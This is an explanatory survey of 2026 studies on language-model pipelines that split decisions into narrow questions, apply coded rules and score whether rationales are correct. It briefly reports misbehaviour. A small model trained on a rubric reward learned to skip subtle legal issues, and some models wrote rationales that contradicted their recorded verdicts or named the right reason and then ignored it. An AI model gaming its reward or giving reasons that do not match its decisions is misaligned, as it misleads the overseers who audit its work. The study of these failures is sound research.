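A model's reply can pass every format check and still lack the information it was meant to provide. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype that turned industrial shift logs into summaries for the next crew, a compliance dashboard and an audit trail. The model received the whole log in a single prompt and had to return the whole summary in JSON, a standard text format with named fields. Every output was valid JSON, but required sections were empty or incomplete, so none met the data contract, which specified the sections that the other software needed. The next crew might have seen no pending tasks in a summary even if there were some.

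The engineers checked whether each output field's value already existed in the log. For over half of the fields it did, including timestamps, severity levels and the operators' descriptions. Code now copies these values. The model answers narrow questions about each log entry, such as which section it belongs in, and code adds the answers to the summary using the entry's identifier. If the model returns a different value for a copied field, the code keeps the original and records the discrepancy.

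The redesign raised the share of summaries that met the contract from 0% to 47%. All the remaining failures came from logs in which the operator had recorded no system conditions, which left some sections blank. The engineers then had the code fill each blank section with a note of what the code had examined and that it had found nothing. This raised the share to 73%, and further fixes of the same kind raised it to 100%.

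Microsoft tested the system only on synthetic logs, and the percentages measure whether the required sections had content, not whether the model classified the entries correctly. The last fixes can also make an omission harder to notice. If the model overlooks a follow-up task, the summary may now state that a review identified none, which would still meet the contract.

### Whether format limits make answers worse

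Format requirements might also lower the quality of the answers themselves. Recent studies disagree about this, partly because they make different comparisons.

Lee and colleagues compared ordinary prose answers with answers in four formats, including JSON. They tested six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on mathematics, science and logic problems. All six were less accurate on average when they answered in a format. Asking for the format in the prompt lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and masking lowered it by another 1.6. Of four closed models, the three newer ones lost almost no accuracy or improved when the prompt only asked for a format, but one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, lost a great deal when masking enforced formats other than JSON.

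Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, compared asking for a format with enforcing it, using three models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of right answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. Many of the right answers given without enforcement were in a form that software could not read, so the share of answers that were both right and usable fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%.

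Ray also had one small model turn requests into calendar entries. Every output was valid with or without enforcement, but enforcement reduced the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48.0%. In nearly all the incorrect entries, only the meeting length was wrong. For example, a request for 30 minutes became 180.

Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open-weight models with and without masking, keeping the prompt and expected format the same. Accuracy with masking consistently matched or exceeded accuracy without it. The gains came mainly from constraints that also used knowledge of the task, such as the number of letters the answer must have.

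Ray's calendar result is puzzling. If the model already wrote valid entries every time, a mask that removes only invalid tokens should have had almost nothing to remove. The two setups probably differed in another way, such as the prompt or the exact spacing and order of fields that the mask required. Ray measures the model, prompt, format and decoding software as one system, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios, which suggests that other differences may explain some of the reported losses.

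Masking alone therefore seems to do little harm when it is set up well, but asking a weaker model to reason and format at the same time can greatly reduce its accuracy. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting models reason freely before they produced the formatted answer. Ray recommends the same approach, "reason free, constrain late", which a pipeline can follow by applying the mask only to the final "yes" or "no". The trace then also contains free reasoning, which may or may not have led to the answer.

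### Whether narrow questions give better verdicts

Splitting a decision into narrow questions makes each question easier to answer but creates more chances for error. Sadowski and Chudziak tested the overall effect with a three-step pipeline. A model picks out the relevant items in the text, then decides whether each condition holds, and a program applies the rule.

Eleven models were tested on 94 cases from each of three tasks. The tasks were to decide whether evidence is hearsay, whether a scientific text describes applying a given method to a given problem, and whether a statement about who may join a clinical trial follows from the trial's criteria.

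The main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of positive verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of truly positive cases that the system finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Few-shot prompting, one of the methods compared, gives the model a few solved examples and then has it classify the new case directly. The table gives averages over all models and tasks, in percent.

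| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | 85.3 | 69.0 | 75.2 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 85.7 | 68.2 | 74.1 |
| Three steps, program applies the rule | 79.4 | 84.7 | 79.8 |
| Same questions, model gives the verdict | 77.7 | 71.2 | 70.1 |

The full pipeline beat few-shot prompting by 4.6 points, a statistically significant difference. It found many more of the positive cases but also raised more false alarms, so it is better suited to screening, where a person reviews whatever the system flags, than to decisions in which a false positive does serious harm.

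The gain was 7.3 points for scientific methods, 3.6 for trial eligibility and 2.8 for hearsay, and the last two were not statistically significant. On hearsay, chain-of-thought prompting scored slightly higher than the pipeline (76.4 against 75.9), so the reason to use the pipeline for that task would have to be its trace.

The last row of the table shows an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to measure its contribution. The model answered the same questions but also gave the verdict itself. F1 fell by 9.7 points, to below the few-shot score. On hearsay, the change made almost no difference, which suggests that most errors there came from the answers and not from combining them. On trial eligibility, F1 fell by 19.9 points.

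Sadowski and Chudziak credit the program's logical reasoning for the difference. That is hard to accept for trial eligibility, where the rule contains almost no logic. It checks that there are a statement and some criteria, and its only other condition is that the statement follows from the criteria, which is the verdict itself. The program just passed along the model's answer. The better explanation is that asking the model again after it had already answered often made the result worse. An auditor also learns very little from a trace for this task, because its one important step restates the verdict.

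*Explainable Rule Application via Structured Prompting*, an earlier paper by the same researchers from 2025, reported a much larger gain on hearsay. OpenAI's o1 reached an F1 of 0.929 with their pipeline, against 0.714 with few-shot prompting. That version of the pipeline included pairs of opposite questions, such as whether a statement was made in court and whether it was made out of court, to counter a tendency to answer "yes". Without the pairs, o1 scored 0.784.

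Four of the other five models scored lower with the paired questions than with few-shot prompting. The fifth, o3-mini, has a reported F1 of 0.867, but its reported precision and recall give an F1 of only 0.80. Without the paired questions, Llama 3.3 70B found every hearsay case, but it did so by labeling about nine in ten cases as hearsay when fewer than half were. In the 2026 study, which used newer models, adding paired questions lowered the average F1 by 5.0 points.

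Narrow questions do not help if the rule that combines their answers cannot determine the correct result. Sadowski and Chudziak also tried their pipeline on diagnosing respiratory infections from symptoms and patient history. It scored an F1 of 0.145, against 0.979 for few-shot prompting. The model had extracted the symptoms correctly, but different illnesses can produce the same symptoms, and choosing between them depends on statistical patterns that the written rule did not contain. An auditor could have agreed with every answer in one of the pipeline's traces and confirmed that the program had applied the rule properly, even though the diagnosis was wrong.

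## How written rules turn the answers into a verdict

Code can guarantee that a pipeline follows its rules, but a good verdict also needs true answers and rules that express the right policy.

### A path through a decision graph

A rule executor often works through a decision graph, which is a set of nodes joined by arrows. At each node, code reads one or more intermediate answers and follows the matching arrow. Lu and colleagues write this step as:

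vₜ₊₁ = δ(vₜ, s)

Here vₜ is the node reached after t steps, s is the complete set of intermediate answers, and δ is the transition function, the code that picks the next node. The executor starts at a fixed node v₀ and stops at a node with no outgoing arrows, which gives the verdict.

The hearsay rule needs three decision nodes, one for each condition. A "no" at any node leads to "not hearsay", while a "yes" leads to the next node or, at the last one, to "hearsay". The remark offered to prove that the bystander was conscious gets a "yes" at the first two nodes and a "no" at the third, so the verdict is "not hearsay".

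Identical answers always lead through the same nodes to the same verdict, because the starting node never changes and δ calls no model. This holds only within one version of the rules, and only if δ covers every answer that can occur, including "unclear" and a blank. The answers can still be wrong, and δ can still fail to match the policy. If a programmer swaps the two arrows at the last node, for example, the executor will classify the conscious bystander's remark as hearsay every time.

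MedDEx, which Lu and colleagues built, has a longer path for lung cancer. Code checks nine conditions in order and stops at the first that fits. Each condition leads to a treatment scenario with its own section of the guidelines. A "driver" is a mutation that makes the tumour grow and that a targeted drug may block.

| Order | Condition | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | distant spread, driver, progression after earlier treatment | later treatment, with driver |
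| 2 | distant spread, driver | first treatment, with driver |
| 3 | distant spread to at most five sites, no earlier treatment | limited spread |
| 4 | distant spread, progression after earlier treatment | later treatment, no driver |
| 5 | distant spread | first treatment, no driver |
| 6 | tumour already removed | treatment after surgery |
| 7 | cancer in the farthest group of lymph nodes | locally advanced, inoperable |
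| 8 | cancer in nodes in the middle of the chest, or a large or invasive tumour | possibly operable |
| 9 | anything else | operable |

One patient's record describes a surgically removed 1.8 cm tumour, cancer in one of two lymph nodes, and a driver mutation. The first five conditions fail because there is no distant spread. The sixth is met, so the executor stops there and returns treatment after surgery, which the patient's clinician had also chosen.

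The executor never used the lymph node answer for this patient. Another system in the comparison missed the affected node, and if MedDEx had made the same mistake, it would have followed the same path. A correct verdict is therefore weak evidence that every answer in the trace is right. Marking which answers the path depended on helps an auditor.

The order of the conditions is also part of the rule. If the second condition came before the first, no patient could reach the first, although neither would look wrong when read alone. Conditions near the end of a group also apply to cases nobody planned for. For example, MedDEx lets the model record a patient's driver status as unknown. A patient with distant spread and unknown status fails the first two conditions and can end up in a scenario for cancers without a driver.

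### What the executor contributes in MedDEx

MedDEx has four stages, two of which call a model.

| Stage | Formula | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| READ | (ŝ, e) = M(x, P) | model M reads the record x, fills in the conditions P as values ŝ and extracts raw evidence e |
| Compute | s = ŝ ∪ F(e) | code F derives further values, such as the cancer's stage, and adds them |
| Execute | O = R(s) | the rule executor R returns the permitted decisions O |
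| WRITE | y = M(x, s, G_O) | the model writes the answer y from the record, the values and the guideline text for O |

For lung cancer, the derived value is a TNM stage. T describes the size and reach of the tumour, N the lymph nodes affected and M any distant spread. A separate model call collects the evidence for the stage.

Lu and colleagues tested MedDEx with three small open-weight models (7 to 8 billion parameters) on three benchmarks. MedGUIDE has 7,747 multiple-choice questions based on decision trees. MEGA-CDP has 7,458 cases in which a system must give both the path through a guideline and the conclusion. LungCURE has 1,000 real lung cancer records, in Chinese and English, with the plans the patients' clinicians wrote.

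The benefit depended on the task. With one of the models, Qwen3-8B, MedDEx scored 96.3 out of 100 for agreement with MEGA-CDP's conclusions, while the best of six methods that left the decision to the model scored 83.7. On MedGUIDE the scores were almost equal, at 69.7% and 69.4%, which Lu and colleagues attribute to questions where the rules leave several options open. But MedDEx made far fewer model calls than some of the other methods, with 2 per question against 20.7 for a system of cooperating medical agents.

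Another experiment tested only the choice among the nine lung cancer scenarios. The executor and the model received the same patient data, including the correct stage. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each chose the reference scenario.

| Who chose | All cases | Distant spread | No distant spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with the list of scenarios | 38.3 | 4.9 | 69.4 |
| Model with the written conditions as well | 59.5 | 49.1 | 69.2 |
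| The same, with chain of thought | 58.3 | 52.1 | 64.2 |
| Model with constrained decoding and no reasoning | 12.0 | 0.0 | 23.3 |
| Rule executor | 79.9 | 86.8 | 73.5 |

The executor beat the best-prompted model by 20.4 points, and almost all of that lead came from patients with distant spread. The five scenarios for these patients overlap, so the order of the conditions matters most there. On a looser measure that accepts any scenario in the right group, the model with chain of thought matched the executor at 94.2%. The model could usually find the right part of the guideline, but it often took the wrong branch within it. The experiment covered only small models, so a frontier model might close much of this gap.

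The executor's 79.9% measures agreement with reference scenarios, not how often it applied the guideline correctly. A fixed program derived those scenarios by searching the clinicians' plans for a diagnosis and treatment keywords. A mismatch can mean that the patient data or the coded rule was wrong, that the clinician departed from the guideline, or that the program misread the plan. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that no independent clinicians judged the cases.

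They then made the executor's inputs worse without changing the executor, whose guarantee held in all four versions of the system. The full system, which had to work out the stage itself, chose the reference scenario in 67.0% of cases. Agreement fell to 65.3% without the code that calculates the stage, to 54.5% without the separate model call for staging evidence, and to 24.7% when the executor received a free-text patient profile and a stage predicted by the model.

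An error at one step can also leave the final plan unchanged. When the stage calculator was removed, the share of exactly correct stages fell from 26.9% to 8.1%, but agreement between the final plans and the clinicians' plans fell by only 1.3 points. Many wrong stages evidently led to the same treatment as the right one. An auditor who looked only at the plans would have missed most of these mistakes.

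The calculator also improved the rationale. The reasoning scored 70.8 out of 100 when the explanation of each stage came from the rule that had set it, and 46.5 when the model wrote its own explanation for the same calculated stages. A language model acting as judge assigned the scores.

### Where the rules come from

People have written rules like these by hand for decades, but for MedDEx, GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the code from existing guidelines. Lu and colleagues say their own checks and review of the code do not replace independent clinical validation.

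If nobody has written a policy, a model can propose rules from examples of past decisions or outcomes. In *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning*, Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 write 30 Python rules in one call for predicting which company founders will succeed. One rule checks whether the founder attended a top-50 university and has sold a company or taken one public. Code runs the rules on all 4,500 founder profiles.

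A rule had to match between 1% and 50% of founders, and those founders had to succeed more often than the 9% average by a statistically significant margin (p < 0.05). In the first round, 63% of the rules were significant, and in the second, 70% were. However, four of the five highest-ranked rules from the second round matched fewer than 1% of founders. The top one, about experience in cybersecurity, matched only about 17 people. Mahesh and colleagues also selected rules using the same founders on whom they later tested the classifier, which probably makes its results look somewhat better than they would on new founders.

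A trace from this system can show exactly which rules matched a founder. But the rules describe what correlated with success in the past, and there is no written policy to check them against. A founder who asks why a degree from a famous university should count would be told that such degrees correlated with past success.

A stricter way to select learned rules is to test them on examples the model has not seen. *RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) does this for the task of finding personal information in court decisions. A model writes text patterns, such as one that matches a day followed by a month and a year. Code runs the patterns on a held-out set of labelled text, groups the errors found in the training text and asks the model for a patch. The system keeps the patch only if the F1 score on the held-out set does not fall or precision improves.

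Patching the rules worked much better with this acceptance test. Rules from a single round of prompting scored an F1 of 74.2 on items with a regular format, such as dates and case numbers, and 7.4 on items defined by meaning, such as names of people and organisations. Repeated patching without the test changed these scores to 63.2 and 38.2, so the patches damaged some rules that had worked. With the test, the scores were 83.5 and 44.4. Scores differ by about 3 points between repeated runs, so the 20-point gain over patching without the test is convincing for regular formats, but the 6-point gain on the other items is less certain.

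The held-out set cannot expose an error that it hardly contains. One pattern for quantities matched only two items there and was right both times. On the final test its class had an F1 of 5.7, because the pattern also matched case numbers such as 1432/03. To avoid trusting such rules too much, RuleChef ranks conflicting rules of equal priority by a cautious estimate of precision, the Wilson lower bound:

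(p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of a rule's matches that were right, n is the number of matches, and z sets the confidence level. With z at the common value of 1.96, a rule that was right in 2 of 2 matches gets 0.34, and one that was right in 95 of 100 gets 0.89.

Kovács and colleagues then repaired the quantity rule by telling the model, in one sentence, not to match numbers of that form. This and similar comments on two other rules took 92 seconds, and the F1 for quantities rose to 35.6. But the score for demographic details, which nobody had commented on, fell from 40.4 to 37.7. Since the patterns always give the same output for the same text, the repair must have caused the drop. Anyone who edits one rule therefore needs to rerun the tests for all of them.

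People can also review readable rules directly. In *From Confusion to Clarity*, Gupta, Giri and Talur (2026) had a model write rules for telling similar categories apart, such as women's Western and ethnic clothing in a shop's catalogue. Each author reviewed a random sample of 50 rules and rejected any that were incorrect, misleading, incomplete or unhelpful. They accepted the rule in 131 of 150 judgements (87.3%). They had also designed the system, and they recommend that domain experts approve the rules where mistakes would be serious.

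If the sample is typical, a rejection rate of one in eight means that three or four of the roughly 28 rules in an average catalogue prompt would fail the review. The rules are also part of a prompt and do not run as code, so even an approved rule does not determine the verdict.

### Weighing the answers instead of chaining them

Some decisions rest on many weak indications, none of which is decisive. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RLIE*, have a model propose up to ten rules in ordinary language and then judge each text by each rule. The answer z is +1 if the rule favours the positive class, −1 if it favours the negative class and 0 if it does not apply. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, learns a weight β for each rule from labelled examples, and code combines the answers:

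p = σ(b + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + βₘzₘ), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ)

Here p is the estimated probability of the positive class, and b is a learned constant. The verdict is positive if p is at least 0.5. Like a decision graph, this formula always gives the same verdict for the same answers, and an auditor can recompute the verdict. Unlike in a decision graph, a single answer need not determine the verdict, because other answers can outweigh it.

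Yang and colleagues compared this combiner with handing the rules back to the model for a final verdict. They used six tasks, including spotting fake reviews and predicting which headline will attract more readers. Averaged over the tasks, the accuracies in percent were:

| Who gave the verdict | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combiner | 73.5 | 71.4 | 69.7 |
| Model with the rules | 70.8 | 69.2 | 67.1 |
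| Model with the rules and weights | 68.6 | 68.8 | 65.5 |
| Model with the rules, weights and combiner's verdict | 71.7 | 69.1 | 68.5 |

The combiner had the best accuracy, or tied for it, in 15 of the 18 combinations of task and model. Giving the model the weights lowered its average accuracy in all three cases. Even when the prompt included the combiner's verdict, the model gave a different one often enough to lower overall accuracy. These results fit the ablation by Sadowski and Chudziak, in which performance fell when the model gave the verdict itself.

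Readers need the weights to understand a weighted rationale. For headlines, one set of learned rules gave a weight of 0.039 to framing the content as a surprise, 0.005 to describing a relatable situation and 0 to urgency. The urgency rule therefore has no effect, and if the constant b is zero, the relatable-situation rule can never outweigh the surprise rule. A rationale that listed the model's three answers without the weights would greatly overstate the role of two of them.

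### Mistakes in the rules

In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) describe rule execution as moving the uncertainty from each decision to the specification, where people can audit it. They still have to find the mistakes in the specification, and a wrong rule affects every case that depends on it, whereas a wrong answer from a model affects only one.

Some mistakes in translating rules into code are obvious. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a model translated short legal statements into code. One translation called a function that did not exist, so it failed to run. The translations with more serious mistakes ran normally. One included a check that was always true and left out the period during which the rule applied. The researchers accepted it as correct and found the mistake only while preparing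 the paper.

An always-true check passes every test in which the right answer is "yes". Exposing it requires a case that fails on that condition alone, such as the conscious bystander for the purpose condition in the hearsay rule. Three yes-or-no answers have only eight combinations, so a lawyer could review them all, but twenty answers have more than a million.

Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, let software find the informative cases. Nine models each translated ten provisions of EU law into logical conditions. One of the nine, Claude Opus 4.6, also matched the corresponding conditions across the translations, and a solver then searched for combinations of answers on which two translations, f_A and f_B, gave different verdicts:

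f_A(s) ⊕ f_B(s) = true

The symbol ⊕ means that exactly one of the two is true. Suppose one version of the hearsay rule requires all three conditions, while another requires "made out of court" and at least one of the other two. The solver would find "yes", "yes" and "no", which are the answers for the conscious bystander. It would also find "yes", "no" and "yes", which cannot occur, because nobody can offer a statement to prove what it asserts if it asserts nothing. A person therefore has to judge what the solver finds.

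About half of the pairs with enough in common to compare disagreed on at least one combination. One disagreement, about contract terms that a consumer has not negotiated individually, arose because a model had joined two conditions with "and" when either was enough. A lawyer can correct that error. Another concerned a system sold to the police that infers people's race from their faces. The EU's AI Act prohibits it under four translations but not under four others. The wording of the exception for law enforcement is disputed, so whoever writes the rule has to choose a reading. If the trace does not record that choice, the verdict will look more certain than the law is.

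Comparing translations cannot reveal a mistake that they all share. Tests have the same weakness when the person who wrote the rule also supplies the expected answers. Bae (2026) avoided this in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* by comparing a handwritten rule with what companies had reported. The rule determines whether a Korean company counts as a small or medium-sized enterprise, and the records cover 10,901 annual disclosures by 1,677 listed companies.

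Korea changed the size limits in 2015, but a transitional provision let companies that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. This exception appears in an addendum, not in the main text of the law. For the 2015–2017 financial years, a rule without the exception agreed with 83–86% of the disclosures. Adding it raised agreement to 89–90%.

The records also bear on a disputed point in the addendum, which does not make clear whether companies that were still too large when the transitional period ended could then claim an ordinary three-year grace period. Bae read it to mean they could not. The two readings give different results for 189 disclosures, of which 130 fit Bae's reading and 59 fit the other. Practice therefore leans toward Bae's reading, but companies can misreport their status, and Bae found no court ruling or official interpretation that settles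 the question.

Most of the remaining disagreements seem to come from missing facts. In a sample of 60, about 32% pointed to company ownership requirements, which the rule omitted, and 27% to grace periods that companies had used before the data began. So even an author who understands the law can write an incomplete rule if the pipeline has no data for one of the conditions.

Vague terms are harder to fix. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) describes how a model turned Article 6 of the EU's data protection law, which sets out when processing personal data is lawful, into code for experts to review. Recurring problems included simplifications and additions that changed the scope of key terms. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), which converts policy documents into rules, warns that ambiguous or context-dependent language can produce incomplete or incorrect rules.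 Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, on American food and medical benefits, concludes that people must review what the models produce. Reviewers can catch a term that the code has narrowed by accident, but they cannot make a vague term precise without changing the policy.

Bae gives an example from German hospitals, which may perform certain operations only if they expect to do enough of them. Health insurers can reject a hospital's forecast if they have "justified substantial doubts". Among hospital sites below the minimum, the share that insurers allowed to operate rose from 34% to 64% over the years studied. Code can compare a number of operations with a minimum, but no formula defines a justified doubt. A pipeline can ask a person or a model whether a doubt is justified and record the answer, but for these hospitals the executor would then do little more than pass that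 answer on.

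## Measuring whether a rationale is correct

People usually test a classifier by its verdict accuracy, which is how often its verdicts are right. This is easy to measure because it requires only the correct class for each case, which is all that most datasets record. But verdict accuracy is a poor guide to whether the rationale is correct, because a pipeline can reach the right verdict from wrong intermediate answers.

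### Four separate measures

For a case with k questions, the pipeline gives answers a₁ … aₖ, supports them with quotations q₁ … qₖ and records a verdict v. The symbol 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

- Truth is the share of answers that match the correct answers a₁* … aₖ*: T = (1/k) Σ 1[aᵢ = aᵢ*].
- Support is the share of answers that the quoted words justify: S = (1/k) Σ 1[qᵢ justifies aᵢ].
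- Validity is whether the rule executor R gets the recorded verdict from the recorded answers: V = 1[R(a₁, …, aₖ) = v].
- Completeness is the share of the rules and facts the case requires (N) that the rationale uses (U): C = |U ∩ N| / |N|.

Averaging each measure over many cases gives four scores for the pipeline.

A rationale can pass one measure and fail another, as an example from Sadowski and Chudziak shows. Arthur told Bill, in English, that he thought Mary had robbed the bank, and a party offers this remark to prove that Arthur knew English. The right answers to the three hearsay questions are "yes", "yes" and "no", so the remark is not hearsay. A pipeline can return that verdict but fail on truth if the model answers "no" to "made out of court" because the text never mentions where the two men spoke. It fails on support if the model answers the purpose question correctly but quotes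 the words about the bank as evidence. If the model answers "yes" to all three questions and then writes "not hearsay" itself, the verdict is right but does not follow from the answers.

A rationale can be incomplete even if it has no other flaws. The simplified hearsay rule omits the question of who is offering Martin's nod as evidence. The answer could change the verdict, so a rationale that follows the rule is incomplete even when "hearsay" is correct.

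Validity is the easiest to check because code can do it. Where only the executor sets the verdict, validity should be 100%, and anything less indicates a bug or a hidden fallback. Checking support requires a reader who has the text, and checking truth requires someone who can answer the questions independently. To measure completeness, the list N has to come from outside the pipeline, because nobody can tell from the pipeline's own rule what that rule leaves out.

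### How right verdicts hide wrong answers

If each of the three hearsay answers is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right in 0.95³, or 85.7%, of cases.

Suppose instead that two conditions are false. A party wants to prove that it was raining, and a witness reports that people in the street opened their umbrellas. This happened out of court, but the people were not asserting anything, so nobody can be offering their assertion as proof. The executor returns "hearsay" only if the model gets the true condition right and both false ones wrong, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.0024. The verdict is therefore right 99.8% of the time, but in about 14% of such cases it is right even though at least one answer is wrong.

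| Conditions truly false | Verdict right | All answers right | Verdict right, some answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (hearsay) | 85.7% | 85.7% | 0% |
| One | 95.5% | 85.7% | 9.8% |
| Two | 99.8% | 85.7% | 14.0% |
| Three | 99.99% | 85.7% | 14.3% |

The model answers equally well in every row. Replacing the genuine hearsay in a test set with cases like the umbrellas would raise verdict accuracy by 14 points without improving the answers.

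In practice, mistakes are rarely independent. If the model always gets the two false conditions wrong together, because it has misread the umbrellas as a statement about the weather, the verdict is right in only 95.3% of cases, and about 5% of cases have a right verdict but a wrong answer. The questions also differ in difficulty, as *LegalBench* notes, so it makes sense to report truth separately for each question. An average of 95% could hide a purpose question that the model gets wrong one time in seven.

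A mistake that does not affect the verdict in one case can change it in another. In Sadowski and Chudziak's contrasting example, a witness testifies that her friend Susan told her Tom was in town, and a party offers this to prove that he was. If the model again assumes that an unspecified place means the courtroom, the verdict changes from "hearsay" to "not hearsay". Checking only the verdict in Arthur's case would not have revealed this mistake.

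Studies of free-text reasoning find the same pattern on a larger scale. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) scored 10,734 reasoning traces from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found flawed reasoning behind 50–69% of their correct answers. The share depends on the cutoff for "flawed", here a score below 0.8. In *ReasoningFlow* (2026), most of the wrong steps played no part in deriving the final answer. For several models, this was more common on multiple-choice questions than on competition mathematics. The researchers attribute the difference to the small number of possible answers, and a yes-or-no verdict has even fewer.

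### Rules found and rules applied

Completeness and truth need separate scores because a system can do well on one and badly on the other. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RuleWeaver*, gave eleven models 96 written scenarios, each with a question that requires five particular rules. The models had to find those five in a pool of 200 and cite them by number. With G as the set of required rules, C as the set of rules the model cited, and A as the cited rules that it applied correctly, the scores are:

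recall = |C ∩ G| / |G|

precision = |A| / |C|

Recall measures completeness. Precision here is closer to what this section calls truth, because misapplying a relevant rule lowers it. A separate 100-point rubric measures the quality of the whole answer, including the intermediate conclusions and how they depend on each other. The table shows some results for scenarios whose five rules came from the same kind of document.

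| Model | Recall | Precision | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69.2 | 74.6 | 53.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.4 | 70.4 | 48.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.9 | 55.1 | 32.5 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 48.3 | 61.6 | 27.7 |

Kimi K2.6 found the most rules but misused nearly half of those it cited. When the five rules came from different kinds of document, Doubao's recall fell to 39.6 while its precision rose to 75.7, so it missed most of the relevant rules but applied the ones it found fairly well. Judged by precision alone, it would seem to be one of the better systems.

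Even among the answers that cited all five rules, 65.6% misapplied at least one, and 74.9% made errors in connecting the steps. Models also scored higher on final answers than on reasoning, earning 36.3% of the available points for the final answer, 21.0% for intermediate conclusions and 14.2% for following the chain of dependencies. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because each criterion is all-or-nothing and one mistake loses all the points for a criterion that covers several steps. Yu and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning modes where they could, and newer models with reasoning switched on would probably do better.

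A rule pipeline avoids much of this difficulty because code applies every rule it contains, however long the list. Omissions occur mainly because the people who wrote the rules left something out.

Recall and precision also have to be considered together, because either is easy to raise alone. A model that cites only one of five applicable rules, an easy one, and applies it properly has a precision of 100% and a recall of 20%. Something similar happened in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025), which turned 24,406 Korean court judgments into trees of legal issues. In one case, an insurer had to pay for a death only if it resulted from a sudden, fortuitous and external accident, so each of those conditions is an issue under the main claim. If a tree has N issues, a model's reasoning earns 2/N points for each issue it mentions and another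 3/N if it also resolves that issue as the court did. The right final order earns 5 points, for a maximum of 10.

When Lee and colleagues trained a small model with this score as its reward, the model resolved more issues correctly but mentioned fewer of them. They suggest that it learned to avoid the subtler issues because reasoning wrongly about an issue hurt the result more than leaving it out. Anyone who tunes a pipeline's prompts to maximise the share of correct steps could get the same effect without noticing.

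### Planted errors and contradictory records

Another way to test a rationale is to plant a known error in the material and see whether the rationale identifies it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, built 2,092 pairs of answers to exam-style questions. Each pair has a correct answer and one with a single planted error: an invented fact, a reversed logical relation, an overstated claim or a missing limitation. Seven models chose the better answer and explained their choice. An eighth model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked whether each explanation named the planted error. General verdicts such as "Answer A is more accurate" did not count, nor did complaints about a different fault.

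Li and colleagues ran this check only on correct verdicts, which can flatter a weak judge. On a set of 245 hard pairs, 75% of GPT-4o-mini's explanations passed. But the model had picked the right answer in only about 27% of those pairs, so the share of all pairs with both a right verdict and a right explanation was:

0.27 × 0.75 ≈ 0.20

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the two figures were 85.7% and 76.9%, so the gap between the models grows from about 11 points to more than 56. The precise values are not very reliable, because the confidence interval for GPT-4o-mini's 75% runs from 25% to 100%, and the hard set consists of pairs that at least one of the seven models got wrong. The change in the gap is still a good reason to check which cases a study included when it scored rationales.

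In *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?*, the physician Ekekezie (2026) studies the opposite group, the rationales behind wrong verdicts. He considers systems in which one model drafts a text, another criticises it and a third uses the criticism to revise the draft. In one of his ten scenarios, a patient takes 20 mg of a drug, up from 15 mg six weeks earlier. The draft recommends 25 mg and must name the "previous dose" to return to if there are side effects. That dose is 20 mg, but the patient's form has a field labelled "Previous Dose" containing 15 mg. A fixed draft names one of these doses, a fixed criticism objects to it, and the model under test decides whether the criticism is correct.

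Ekekezie tested six models at various levels of reasoning effort. He averaged each model's accuracy on correct criticisms with its accuracy on mistaken ones, so guessing scores 0.5. GPT-5.2 scored 0.156 without reasoning and 0.942 at its highest effort. Another model then read the rationales for all 2,383 wrong verdicts. In 178 of these trials, the criticism had stated the right interpretation, and the tested model acknowledged it in every rationale. In all but two, it then followed the label on the form instead. A rationale can therefore contain the correct reason even when the model disregards it in reaching a verdict, so a grader that only checks whether the correct reason appears will pass the rationale.

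In some trials the rationale and the recorded verdict contradicted each other. In one, GPT-5-mini generated a rationale for rejecting a mistaken criticism, but recorded the criticism as correct. In another, it generated a rationale for rejecting a correct criticism, but again recorded the criticism as correct. The second trial counted as a success, and nobody examined its rationale because the analysis covered only wrong verdicts. Ekekezie found individual examples of these contradictions but did not measure how often they occur.

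A rule pipeline can fail in the same way inside each model call. If the model writes a reason that supports "no" and then records "yes", the executor uses the "yes". Validity is still perfect because the verdict follows from the recorded answers. The check for support therefore has to compare both the quotation and the written reason with the recorded answer.

All ten of Ekekezie's scenarios also have the right value in the field labelled "Current". A model that always chose this field, without interpreting "previous", would get a perfect score, so verdict accuracy could not reveal this weakness in the scenarios.

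### Who decides what is correct

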